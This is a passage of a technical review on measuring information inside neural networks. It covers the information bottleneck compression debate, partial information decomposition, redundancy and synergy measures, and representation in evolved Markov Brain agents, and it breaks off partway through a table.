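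The result deserved to be taken seriously. The 50 networks followed very similar paths despite starting from different weights, and the two phases also appeared with a different, non-symmetrical rule. The 4,096 patterns were all the possible inputs, so sample size was not a problem. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also argued for limited precision. Exact mutual information stays the same if someone shuffles which input produces which pattern, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. A little noise makes the distances between patterns count, and binning has a similar effect. On this view, binning is meant to ignore differences too small to matter.

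Some of their evidence already suggested that compression is not always good. In networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed much of the layers' information about the label.

### Networks that learn without compressing

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range of activity seen during training into 100 bins, the hidden layers' information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained to recognise handwritten numerals, using a different estimation method based on added noise.

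They explained the difference with a one-neuron model like the example above, but with normally distributed inputs. As the weight increases, the binned information of a tanh neuron rises and then drops towards 1 bit, because nearly all inputs end up in the two outermost bins. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. Half of its inputs give 0, but the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight increases, so the information keeps growing.

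Three further experiments tested the rest of the theory. Saxe and colleagues trained networks of linear neurons, for which they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. These networks did not compress, yet some of them did well on new examples. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. Tanh networks also compressed as before when every training step used the complete training set, which removes the randomness from the steps, so compression does not require random wandering.

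Another objection is that a difference in measured information between two networks does not show that they compute different functions. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different amounts of measured information. We can make such a pair by multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten. The outputs stay the same, but the hidden values are ten times as large and spread over more bins of a given width.

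Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the public review of the conference paper. They accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases, according to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues responded with two other estimators and again found no compression. Of the 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, based on a review by Bernhard Geiger, six observed the compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

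### Bins that adapt to the network

The fixed bins may have been a weakness of the ReLU experiment. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the highest activity in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and between epochs. If the largest value of the whole training run sets the range, a layer with small values may fall entirely into the lowest bin, which hides any changes within that bin.

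Chelombiev and colleagues therefore chose new bins for each layer and epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activity levels. In the tanh example, eight such bins would hold one output each, so the neuron's measured entropy would be 3 bits whether its weight was 1 or 10. They also scaled the noise in the noise-based estimator to the highest activity in the layer.

With these methods, ReLU networks of the same design compressed, only gained information about the input, or did neither, depending on their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 starts, their curves were nearly flat. Three other activation functions without an upper limit (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) showed compression even on average, so saturation can't be the only cause of compression. Tanh still compressed most. Adaptive bins could not separate all of its saturated values, because some were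 identical even in 64-bit arithmetic.

These results are evidence against a simple rule that tanh compresses and ReLU does not, but they give little support to the claim that compression explains good performance. Among the ReLU networks, accuracy on new examples was unrelated to compression in the hidden layers and correlated only with compression in the output layer. Adaptive bins also make it harder to say that one layer discarded what another kept. If each layer has its own bins at each epoch, two measurements of 8 bits may reflect differences in activation of very different sizes.

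### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues instead had each hidden neuron add a small random number to its output, both during and after training, so the next layer had to work with the noisy value. The mutual information is then finite without any bins, and information lost at one layer is unavailable to the layers that follow. A convolutional network for handwritten numerals made about 50 validation errors without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1, but about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

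One noisy tanh neuron and four input values illustrate what the information measures. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. Before training, the weight is zero and all four inputs give the same output, apart from noise. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart until the neuron distinguishes all four inputs and the information reaches 2 bits. Later, the outputs for the first class approach the lower limit of tanh and merge one after another, lowering the information each time. Once all three are indistinguishable, the neuron only separates the two classes, and the information is 0.81 bits.

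The same thing happened in a noisy version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. The activity of a three-neuron layer can be plotted as a point in a cube. The points for different inputs spread out until about epoch 28, and the measured information rose. From about epoch 80 they began to cluster, saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners, and the measured information fell. When Goldfeld and colleagues kept the weights from growing, which prevented most of the saturation, the clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new examples rose from 97% to 98%.

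In these noisy networks, the binned entropy rose and fell with the true information. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had measured clustering, in which inputs from the same class gather into tight groups. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen a real change in how the network arranges its inputs, but, as Saxe and colleagues had argued, it cannot have been a loss of mutual information in a network without noise. Clustering can also occur without saturation. A purely linear network formed clusters and compressed, although the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues had not.

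The amount of noise is still a choice, like the bin width. With enough noise, the three inputs of the first class in the one-neuron example are indistinguishable from the start. Their merging then doesn't affect the information, which rises as the two classes separate. Accurate estimates also require many more samples as layers get wider. For one small network, guaranteeing an error of about 10% required four billion samples in theory, so Goldfeld and colleagues used four million and checked that adding more made no difference.

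### Exact measurements in networks with few values

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided choosing bins by limiting the values each neuron could take, to at most 256 (8 bits) in their main experiments. The network rounded its activations in every forward pass, including during training, so each layer passed only rounded values to the next. They used the same 4,096 inputs as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, which make up the entire distribution, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly.

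The output layer compressed in both the tanh and ReLU networks. The only hidden layer that compressed in either network was the last one in the tanh network, and the earlier tanh layers stayed close to the ceiling throughout. Lorenzen and colleagues take this to confirm that the original compression phase was not merely an artefact of binning, and that some networks don't have one. The first conclusion holds for only part of the original result, in which all the hidden layers compressed.

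To see how much the picture depends on the bins, they also measured ordinary networks, without the rounding, using three different numbers of bins.

| Bins | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Both phases visible in each layer | Information about the label sometimes increases from one layer to the next |
| 100 | Higher readings; phases remain in the layers that can still be told apart | No compression phase |
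| 256 | Higher again; similar to the exact results for the 8-bit network | Higher again; similar to the exact results for the 8-bit network |

The measurement has failed in the ReLU network with 30 bins, because the true information cannot increase as the measured value does. This increase can arise as it did in the two-neuron example, where the bins hid a difference until a later neuron made it visible.

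Thirty bins are slightly coarser than 5-bit values, which allow 32 levels. When Lorenzen and colleagues limited the neurons to 4 bits, or 16 levels, more layers became distinguishable, but the network also learned the task less well. So at least some of the detail that coarse bins ignore is useful to the network. The 32-bit networks showed almost no information loss between layers. Networks for recognizing handwritten digits showed a similar trade-off. With a layer of only two neurons, the curves were informative but accuracy was about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but the measured values for their hidden layers were all at the maximum.

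Nothnagel and Geiger object that this kind of study has far too few samples. Eight neurons with 256 possible values each have about 10¹⁹ joint patterns, and by their standard a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. The objection is sound for the images of numerals, which are a sample from a much larger set, but not for the 4,096 synthetic patterns, which are the whole set. A reading of 12 bits is correct for the synthetic patterns, though it is no better at telling layers apart.

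In their own experiments, Nothnagel and Geiger used neurons with only two values and concentrated on layers of at most ten neurons. They trained 375 such networks on four data sets. Most compressed, with the layers' information about the input typically ending at least 25% below its highest value. But the rank correlation between the information a layer had kept and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and the design of the network. They suggest that a layer can lose information either because it drops irrelevant details or because it fails to keep what the task requires, but a fall in entropy does not show which has happened.

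Unlike the earlier tanh networks, the two-valued networks often had their highest information about the input at the start of training. In the tanh networks, small initial weights had crowded the values into a few central bins, as in the first row of the tanh table. The binning therefore caused part of the initial rise in information as well as the later fall.

As of 2026, few of the original claims hold in general. Some networks go through a compression phase and others learn without one, and compression neither guarantees good performance nor requires random training steps. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings partly to the difficulty of estimating mutual information, but says the idea of compression still inspires new research.

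### What the curves can still locate

An entropy reading can help locate a change inside a network if it is below the ceiling and its resolution matches what the next layer receives. Two of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks meet these conditions reasonably well. In one, which recognised 96.8% of handwritten numerals, the last hidden layer had an entropy slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. This suggests that the layer had nearly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each numeral, so that the differences between one handwritten 7 and another had disappeared. Many other sets of patterns have the same entropy, but the network's high accuracy makes this explanation the most likely.

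In the other network, which sorted images of clothes, the entropy of the last hidden layer rose towards that of the layer before it. Equal entropies would mean that the last layer is a reversible function of the one before, so no inputs merged between them. But a layer can rearrange information without losing any, and the output layer, which can only add up weighted values, may need the rearranged version to get the answer right. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore go too far in calling the last hidden layer obsolete.

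When the measured entropy of whole layers is at its maximum, smaller parts may still show a change. In Goldfeld and colleagues' convolutional network without noise, all three hidden layers had a measured entropy of about 13.3 bits at every epoch, even with just two bins per neuron. Yet most individual neurons in the third layer gradually lost entropy during training. Goldfeld and colleagues also measured the distances between the patterns for different images. In the first two layers, these distances separated the numerals hardly better than distances between raw pixels did. In the third layer and the output layer, distances within a class clearly differed from distances between classes after a single epoch. The distances thus show where the classes separate, which the entropy of whole layers does not.

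Measuring a layer's information about a specific part of the input can also help. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 relevant to the task and 70 irrelevant. The hidden layer's information about the complete input showed no compression phase. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the other 30 increased. The total alone would not have shown that the network was learning to ignore the irrelevant inputs.

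Some researchers have replaced the entropy estimate with a test of what they can reconstruct. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, took nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each convolutional layer, they tried to reconstruct small patches of the layer's own input from its output, using the best linear formula. Their score is the fraction of the variation in the patches that the reconstruction gets right:

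$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}$$

This measure does distinguish layers. In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. The score depended more consistently on the number of independent directions of variation in a layer's input, relative to its number of output channels, than on depth. In one network, layers that expand the number of channels scored close to 1 at every depth.

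A low score therefore often results from the layer's shape, and a layer with random weights may score just as low. So Spiridonov and colleagues also scored each layer with random weights on the same patches and subtracted that score, which leaves the part due to training. The difference followed no uniform pattern across networks. The score also depends on the reconstruction method. A more flexible formula can recover details that a linear one misses, so a layer that scores 0.4 may still preserve some of the other 60% of the variation.

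A network with random weights is a useful baseline for entropy too. If the measured entropy is log₂ N in both a trained layer and a random one, the measurement has not detected any effect of training. Anyone who finds a long flat stretch in a language model's entropy profile should make the same comparison before concluding that the layers do nothing.

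## What happens when nodes repeat information or hold it only jointly?

Measuring neurons one at a time avoids the ceiling that makes whole layers look alike, but a single node's score doesn't reflect what the other nodes hold. In the three-bit program from the first section, whose output is (A XOR B) AND C, C has 0.311 bits of information about the output. If the program copies C into two nodes, each scores 0.311 bits. The scores add up to 0.623, but the two nodes together still have only 0.311 bits, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Information that each of several nodes carries by itself is called redundancy.

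Scores for single nodes can also be too low. If A and B are independent fair bits, each alone provides zero bits of information about A XOR B, but together they provide 1 bit. This is called synergy. In evolved networks, Bohm and colleagues call such information encrypted.

In the original program, measuring what each node adds to all the others corrected most of these errors. That method also fails when C is copied, because both copies score zero and removing every node that scores zero would lose C altogether. Copies are common in program trees, because a tree that uses C in two places needs two leaves for it.

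### Identical values, equivalent values and correlation

Comparing nodes on every test easily finds those with identical values, but nodes can also hold the same information in different values. For example, C and NOT C always have different values, but each determines the other, and each has 0.311 bits of information about the output. Two discrete nodes X and Z hold the same information exactly when H(X|Z) and H(Z|X) are both zero. However, estimates of both quantities can also be zero for two unrelated layers if both layers are at the estimate ceiling.

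Correlated nodes share only part of their information. Suppose D is a copy of C with a random error one time in ten. C and D share 0.531 bits, and D has 0.172 bits about the output. D adds no information about the output once C is known, but C adds 0.140 bits once D is known, so D cannot fully replace C.

The overlap may also be unrelated to the output. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, two neurons might both respond to the thickness of the pen stroke, which doesn't indicate the digit. Their activity would correlate even if each held different information about the digit.

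### Three-way mutual information

An obvious way to measure an overlap is to extend mutual information to three variables:

$$I(X_1;X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) - I(X_1;Y|X_2)$$

For two copies of C and the program's output, this gives 0.311 − 0 = 0.311 bits, which is the repeated information. But for A, B and A XOR B, it gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Three variables can't share a negative amount of information, so this result can't be the amount they share. The minus sign means that learning B increases what A reveals about the XOR.

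Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain the negative values by showing that the three-way quantity mixes redundancy with synergy. (They subtract in the opposite order, so XOR gets +1 bit in their paper.) The result is zero if a pair of nodes has equal amounts of both, or neither. With a fourth variable, pure redundancy and pure synergy can give the same value. Three copies of a random bit Y give +1 bit, and so do three independent bits whose XOR is Y.

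### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer's solution, partial information decomposition, splits the information that two source nodes have about a target Y into four parts: redundant information R, information unique to each source (U₁ and U₂), and synergistic information S. The parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

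$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

The three-way mutual information is therefore R − S. In the two simple examples, the equations determine every part if none is negative. The copies of C have 0.311 bits of redundancy and their other parts are zero, while A and B have 1 bit of synergy about their XOR.

In general, however, there are "three equations and four unknowns" (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*), so one of the parts, usually the redundancy, has to be defined before the others can be calculated. The AND gate at the root of the three-bit program shows how much the results depend on this choice. Its inputs, C and the XOR node, each carry 0.311 bits about the output and together carry 0.811 bits.

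| Definition of redundancy | Redundant (bits) | Unique to each input (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two mutual informations | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A variant that is zero for independent sources | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |

Both rows satisfy the equations. One argument for the first row is that a 0 on either input forces the output to 0, so both inputs can give the same evidence about the output. An argument for the second row is that the inputs are independent bits, so it is hard to see what information one could repeat from the other.

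Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least information that any source gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes. This also gives 0.311 bits for the AND gate. But critics soon found that the result seems wrong when the sources are independent bits A and B and the target is the pair (A, B). Each source should have 1 bit of unique information, but the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and therefore 1 bit of synergy. It compares only how much the sources reveal, not whether they reveal the same thing.

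The definition in the first row of the table, minimum mutual information, has the same fault. In another example, one node holds the bits D and A, another holds D and B, and the target consists of D and A XOR B. Unlike the nodes in the (A, B) case, these nodes repeat one bit, D, and must be read together to get A XOR B. In both cases, each node has 1 bit about the target and the two together have 2, so a definition that uses only these three numbers gives the same result for both.

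One remedy is to require that the redundancy of two sources equal their mutual information when the target is just a copy of both. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no definition can meet this requirement, keep Williams and Beer's basic axioms and avoid negative parts all at once for every number of sources. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on the best. A reported amount of synergy therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

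### How many neurons does it take to read the label?

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used the decomposition to ask how many neurons an observer must read at once to obtain a typical piece of information about the correct label. For each part Π of the information, they took the smallest number of neurons m that provides it. Representational complexity is the average of these numbers, weighted by the size of the parts:

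$$C = \frac{1}{I(T;Y)}\sum_{\alpha} \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha$$

Here T is the layer's activity, Y is the label, and α runs over the parts. A complexity of 1 means single neurons provide all the information, and a complexity equal to the number of neurons means an observer learns nothing without reading all of them. With two neurons, the formula reduces to 1 + S/I(T;Y). The inputs of the AND gate have a complexity of 1.62 or 1.23, depending on which row of the table one accepts.

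Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 networks on handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of five neurons each and rounded its activations to eight levels during both training and measurement. The networks recognised 99.9% of the training images and 95.1% of new ones. Complexity fell during training in all three layers, and it was lower in each layer than in the one before. In ten networks that classified small photographs, the complexity of two five-neuron layers stayed level until about the tenth epoch and then fell to nearly 1.

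The output format could have caused the fall in complexity, since an output layer with one neuron per class has a complexity of exactly 1. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore also trained networks to give the numeral in binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46. The hidden layers still ended up below 1.46.

A fall in complexity doesn't show that a network has learned a general rule. When Ehrlich and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, complexity peaked around epoch 200 and then fell on the training images, but it stayed much higher on the test images.

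The values also depend on the chosen definition of redundancy, which compares the possibilities that each neuron's value rules out. For example, Ehrlich and colleagues consider four neurons that encode four labels, with two neurons holding the first binary digit and two holding the second. Their measure gives a complexity of 1.21, although an observer can read each digit from a single neuron, which would suggest a complexity of 1. They also tried two measures that don't use the decomposition. Both fell at some stage of training, but neither was consistently lower in later layers. The evidence that complexity falls during training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls from layer to layer.

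### The cost of adding nodes

The layers had only five neurons because a full decomposition of six or more is impractical. Three sources already produce mixed parts, such as information available either from the first node alone or from the other two read together.

| Source nodes | Mutual informations that the parts must match | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
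| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | over 7.8 million |
| 8 | 255 | over 5 × 10²² |

Faster algorithms don't remove the problem. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) reduces the calculation to one matrix multiplication, but the matrix needs a row and a column for every part. With six sources, it has about 6 × 10¹³ entries.

Analysing a random sample of five neurons from a wider layer misses any synergy with neurons outside the sample, and may count information as synergistic although an unsampled neuron holds all of it. It is safer to combine neurons into groups and treat each group as one source. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that with groups of d neurons, the true complexity is at least the measured value and at most d times that value, which is a useful bound for pairs but not for groups of 200. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses just two groups in each layer of a model that answers questions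 about images, one for the image and one for the question. This makes the decomposition feasible to compute, but it cannot locate anything within a group.

### Averages that need no definition of redundancy

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid the disputed definition by not calculating the individual parts at all. They calculate two averages from ordinary mutual information:

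$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\ldots,X_n;Y)} \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y|\text{all other sources})}{I(X_1,\ldots,X_n;Y)}$$

The average degree of redundancy, r̄, is the number of nodes that can each supply a typical piece of the information alone. The average degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the number of nodes that are each necessary for a typical piece. The number of terms grows only linearly with the number of nodes. The three-bit program provides some examples.

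| Sources | Target | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of C | Program's output | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | A XOR B | 0 | 2 |
| A, B and C | Program's output | 0.38 | 1.85 |
| A, B and two copies of C | Program's output | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| A, B and the XOR node | A XOR B | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the information is backed up even though no node copies another. Only the XOR node is informative by itself, but A and B together can replace it, so losing any one of the three nodes destroys no information.

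Gutknecht and colleagues applied both averages to digit networks much like those of Ehrlich and colleagues, again with three layers of five neurons. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer of all ten networks. By the end, the first layer had less redundancy than the other two in every network, but the order of those two varied. These results hold under any definition of redundancy. They support the idea that training makes the label easier to read from single neurons, but they don't show a steady progression from layer to layer.

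They also cast doubt on one interpretation of the earlier study. In *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), a University of Göttingen press release, Ehrlich says that the neurons "become specialised". Low complexity cannot establish this, because five neurons that each hold the entire label also have a complexity of 1. Specialised neurons would hold information that the others lack, so falling vulnerability suggests that the neurons' information increasingly overlaps.

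Vulnerability also helps predict damage. When Gutknecht and colleagues disabled single neurons, the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with each neuron's contribution to v̄. They then trained networks while silencing one random neuron in a layer at each step. This lowered the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold, and disabling one of its neurons reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. Vulnerability doesn't predict damage perfectly because a trained network may not use the redundant information in its other neurons.

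These averages can be calculated for wide layers without being informative there. Gutknecht and colleagues also studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with up to 2,048 sources per layer. When the middle layer had 128 neurons, the vulnerability of every layer was practically zero throughout training, probably because of the estimate ceiling again. If the remaining 2,047 values still identify every image in the sample, no single value can appear necessary. Redundancy did distinguish layers, and was higher in the reconstructing half than in layers of the same size in the compressing half.

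### Synergy between parts of language models

Language models have far too many parts for a full decomposition, so *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) analysed pairs of parts. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the parts were attention heads, which bring information from earlier text into the processing of the current token (a word or piece of a word). In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they were experts, which are alternative subnetworks. The model uses only a few of them for each token.

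Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length of each head's output vector at each token while the models wrote 100-token responses. For each pair of heads, they treated the current lengths as the sources and the later lengths as the target. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads by each measure, and subtracted one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. In published training snapshots of Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced the models' scores on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced them least. The random heads came from the whole model, so this comparison does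 not separate the effect of synergy from the effect of being in the middle layers.

It is less clear that the ranking measures how heads combine information. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study defined redundancy as minimum mutual information. Under this definition, two independent bits A and B have synergy about the target (A, B), even though they do not interact. Two heads that each predict only their own future are a very similar case. The study also measured information about the heads' later activity, not the model's answer, so the result doesn't show where information about the answer becomes joint. Because it measured only pairs of heads, it could not detect synergy that requires three or more.

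*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines groups of up to three heads. In all three models it covers, including GPT-2 and BERT, the information shared by three heads was always less than the sum for their three pairs. The paper interprets this as redundancy in early layers. This seems to agree with Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, but the figures for BERT are suspicious. Nearly every pair of heads in its first layer has the same mutual information, 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that can be estimated from 500 samples. If the estimates were at this ceiling, every pair would look fully redundant and every group of three would fall short of the sum of its pairs, even if the heads had nothing in common.

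## How is information spread in evolved and trained networks?

Arend Hintze, Christoph Adami and their colleagues have evolved many controllers with on-off memory nodes for simulated agents and developed measures of where these controllers keep information. Ten nodes form only 1,023 combinations, so researchers can examine all of them, whereas a language model has too many parts for this. A computer can also record the state of every node at every time step. Because the agents act over many time steps, their nodes can hold information that is no longer present in the input.

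### Information beyond the sensors

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved agents to play a simple game in which a block falls diagonally, to the left or right, through a world 20 units wide and 20 units high. The agent moves along the bottom row and has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It has four upward-facing sensors, two on each side of a two-unit blind spot. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns reveal the block's size, and working out its direction takes at least two time steps, so an agent needs memory to play well.

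Some of the agents had a Markov Brain, a network of nodes that are either on or off. Each of its logic gates reads up to four nodes, finds their pattern in a table, and sets the values of up to four nodes for the next time step. The genome, a string of numbers, encodes the wiring and the tables, so mutations can change both. Other agents had a neural network that used weighted sums and the tanh function instead of logic tables, and its wiring could also evolve. Both types had four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes.

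The mutual information between the environment E and the agent's non-sensor nodes M is a poor measure of memory, because it also counts copies of what the sensors currently show. By that standard, a camera would represent the world very well. Marstaller and colleagues therefore count only what M reveals about E once the sensor states S are known. They call this quantity representation:

$$R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) - H(E|M,S)$$

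When a small block passes over the blind spot, all four sensors are off. A node that switched on earlier because the block was moving left still holds information about the block's direction, and R includes that information. A node that only copies a sensor adds nothing to R.

R can be larger than the information the nodes in M hold by themselves. Suppose the block's direction and a sensor's state are independent fair bits, and a memory node stores their XOR. The node alone provides no information about the direction, but it provides 1 bit to an observer who also knows the sensor's state, so R is 1 bit. This effect seems common in practice. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, note that the three-way mutual information between world, sensors and internal states is mostly negative, which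 means that synergy outweighs redundancy.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 populations each of Markov Brains and neural networks for 10,000 generations and tested every agent on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Markov Brains evolved perfect play in 18 runs, while the best neural network made 77 of the 80 decisions correctly. R increased over the generations in both types but ended higher in the Markov Brains. At the end of the runs, the rank correlation between R and the share of correct decisions was 0.55 among the Markov Brains and −0.10 among the neural networks. The correlation for the neural networks was not significantly different from zero.

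Two other measurements suggest that the Markov Brains came to depend on memory. The mutual information between the sensors and the motors one step later rose and then fell, although the entropy of the motors stayed about the same. The current sensor readings therefore determined less and less of what the agents did. R was higher for the state of the world one step earlier than for its current state, and higher still for two steps earlier, but lower for three. Marstaller and colleagues attribute this peak to the time needed to detect the block's direction.

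The weaker results for the neural networks are harder to interpret. To calculate R, Marstaller and colleagues recorded each internal value only as negative or not, although the networks used the exact values. They argue that this does not bias R, because the terms that depend on bin size cancel out. But that argument holds only for very small bins, and here each bin covers half of the neuron's range. Binarising can only reduce R, so some of the difference between the two types of network may come from the measurement. Using exact values would probably not help, since a tanh network can give every sequence of inputs its own pattern, and R would then be close to its maximum whether or not the network played well.

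Even an accurate R shows that the nodes hold information, not that the network uses it. Marstaller and colleagues found that R stayed roughly constant in earlier neural networks with fixed wiring while the agents improved. Hintze and colleagues suggest that such results occur because recurrent networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs, probably retain some information about the environment because of how they are built, but have to evolve ways of using it.

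### Smeared information

R can also be calculated for one fact about the block and one node at a time. Hintze and colleagues did this for three facts (the block's size, its direction, and which side of the agent it is on) and ten internal nodes. The result is a table of 30 values:

$$r_{ci} = I(E_c;M_i|S)$$

Here c is the fact and i is the node. If someone designed a controller by hand, they would probably give each fact its own node, so most of the table would be zeros. Hintze and colleagues call information smeared if one node holds several facts or several nodes hold the same fact. They measure both kinds by adding up overlaps, and define the overlap of two values as the smaller of the two:

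$$\text{smearing within nodes} = \sum_i \sum_{c<d} \min(r_{ci}, r_{di})$$

$$\text{smearing across nodes} = \sum_c \sum_{i<j} \min(r_{ci}, r_{cj})$$

For example, if a node holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location, the three overlaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the node contributes 0.7 bits to the first sum.

They compared Markov Brains with recurrent networks and with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have extra machinery for keeping or discarding stored values. They evolved each type in 400 separate populations, on a version of the game with 64 starting conditions. Perfect players emerged in 154 of the Markov Brain runs, 130 of the recurrent network runs and 64 of the LSTM runs.

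Among these perfect players, Markov Brains had the least smearing of both kinds and recurrent networks had the most. In Markov Brains, particular nodes came to hold the block's direction early in evolution. In recurrent networks, nearly all the nodes held some information about it. Hintze and colleagues think the wiring causes this difference. Nearly everything in a recurrent network or an LSTM connects to everything else, so changing one weight can affect the entire network, whereas changing one gate in a Markov Brain affects only the nodes that depend on it.

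The sums have several weaknesses as measures of spread. They grow with the total amount of information, so a network that holds twice as much in the same pattern scores twice as high. They also compare only how much information the nodes hold, so the overlap is the same whether two nodes both hold the direction of small blocks or one holds the direction of small blocks and the other the direction of large ones. Information that two nodes hold only jointly adds nothing to either sum, even though it is spread over both. Later experiments found that Markov Brains often store information this way, so the sums could make them look more localised than they are.

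Hintze and colleagues also tested the perfect players with noisy sensors. At each step, each sensor had a certain probability of receiving a random value instead of the real one. Markov Brains were the most robust, followed by LSTMs and then recurrent networks, so the types with more smearing were less robust. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smearing makes networks vulnerable to noise, but the evidence is thin because they fitted their trend line to just three points, the averages for the three types. Markov Brains also differ from the other two in having on-off nodes and sparse wiring, and either could explain their robustness. Comparing more and less smeared networks of the same type would be a better test.

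All these networks, including the LSTMs, learned by mutation and selection. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained by gradient descent might distribute their information differently.

### Giving every set of nodes its own column

Bohm and colleagues' information fragmentation analysis can find information that several nodes hold jointly. It uses a table called a fragmentation matrix, with a row for each feature to be predicted and a column for every possible set of nodes. Each entry is the mutual information between the set and the feature, divided by the feature's entropy. An entry of 1 means that the set predicts the feature perfectly.

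The three-bit program from the first section, whose output is (A XOR B) AND C, provides a small example. If the nodes are the inputs A, B and C, the matrix has seven columns:

| Feature | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program's output | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |

The next step is to choose a threshold θ, the fraction of the feature's entropy that a set must account for. Bohm and colleagues call a set distinct if it reaches the threshold and contains no smaller set that also does. The fragmentation of the feature is the size of the smallest distinct set:

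$$F_\theta = \min\{\,|S| : I(S;Y) \ge \theta H(Y)\,\}$$

Here Y is the feature and |S| is the number of nodes in the set S. With θ = 1, the fragmentation of A XOR B is 2 and that of the program's output is 3. If we require only 30% of the entropy, the fragmentation of the output drops to 1, because C alone provides 38%. The pair A and B is then also a distinct set, since neither bit reaches the threshold by itself.

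High fragmentation does not always mean synergy. If two nodes each hold one of a feature's two independent bits, the feature's fragmentation is 2, although an observer can read each bit separately. Bohm and colleagues use the term "encryption" only when the separate nodes reveal nothing. A referee of their paper thought the new method's benefit would remain largely unclear until someone compared its results with those of existing methods, such as ones based on transfer entropy.

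### A delay line that encrypts its contents

Bohm and colleagues first used the method on a memory task called n-back. The controller receives one random bit at each time step, and its five outputs have to repeat the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. The controller has eight memory nodes, which form 255 nonempty sets, so the fragmentation matrix has 5 rows and 255 columns. Bohm and colleagues evolved 250 populations of Markov Brains for 40,000 generations, and 100 of them produced a perfect solution.

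An engineer would probably solve the task by passing each bit along a chain of nodes, and at least one of the perfect brains did just that. Others were more complicated. Bohm and colleagues describe four brains, chosen to show a range of complexity:

| Brain | Outputs that need more than one memory node | Encryption among the memory nodes |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | None |
| b | None | A cycle that involves four nodes |
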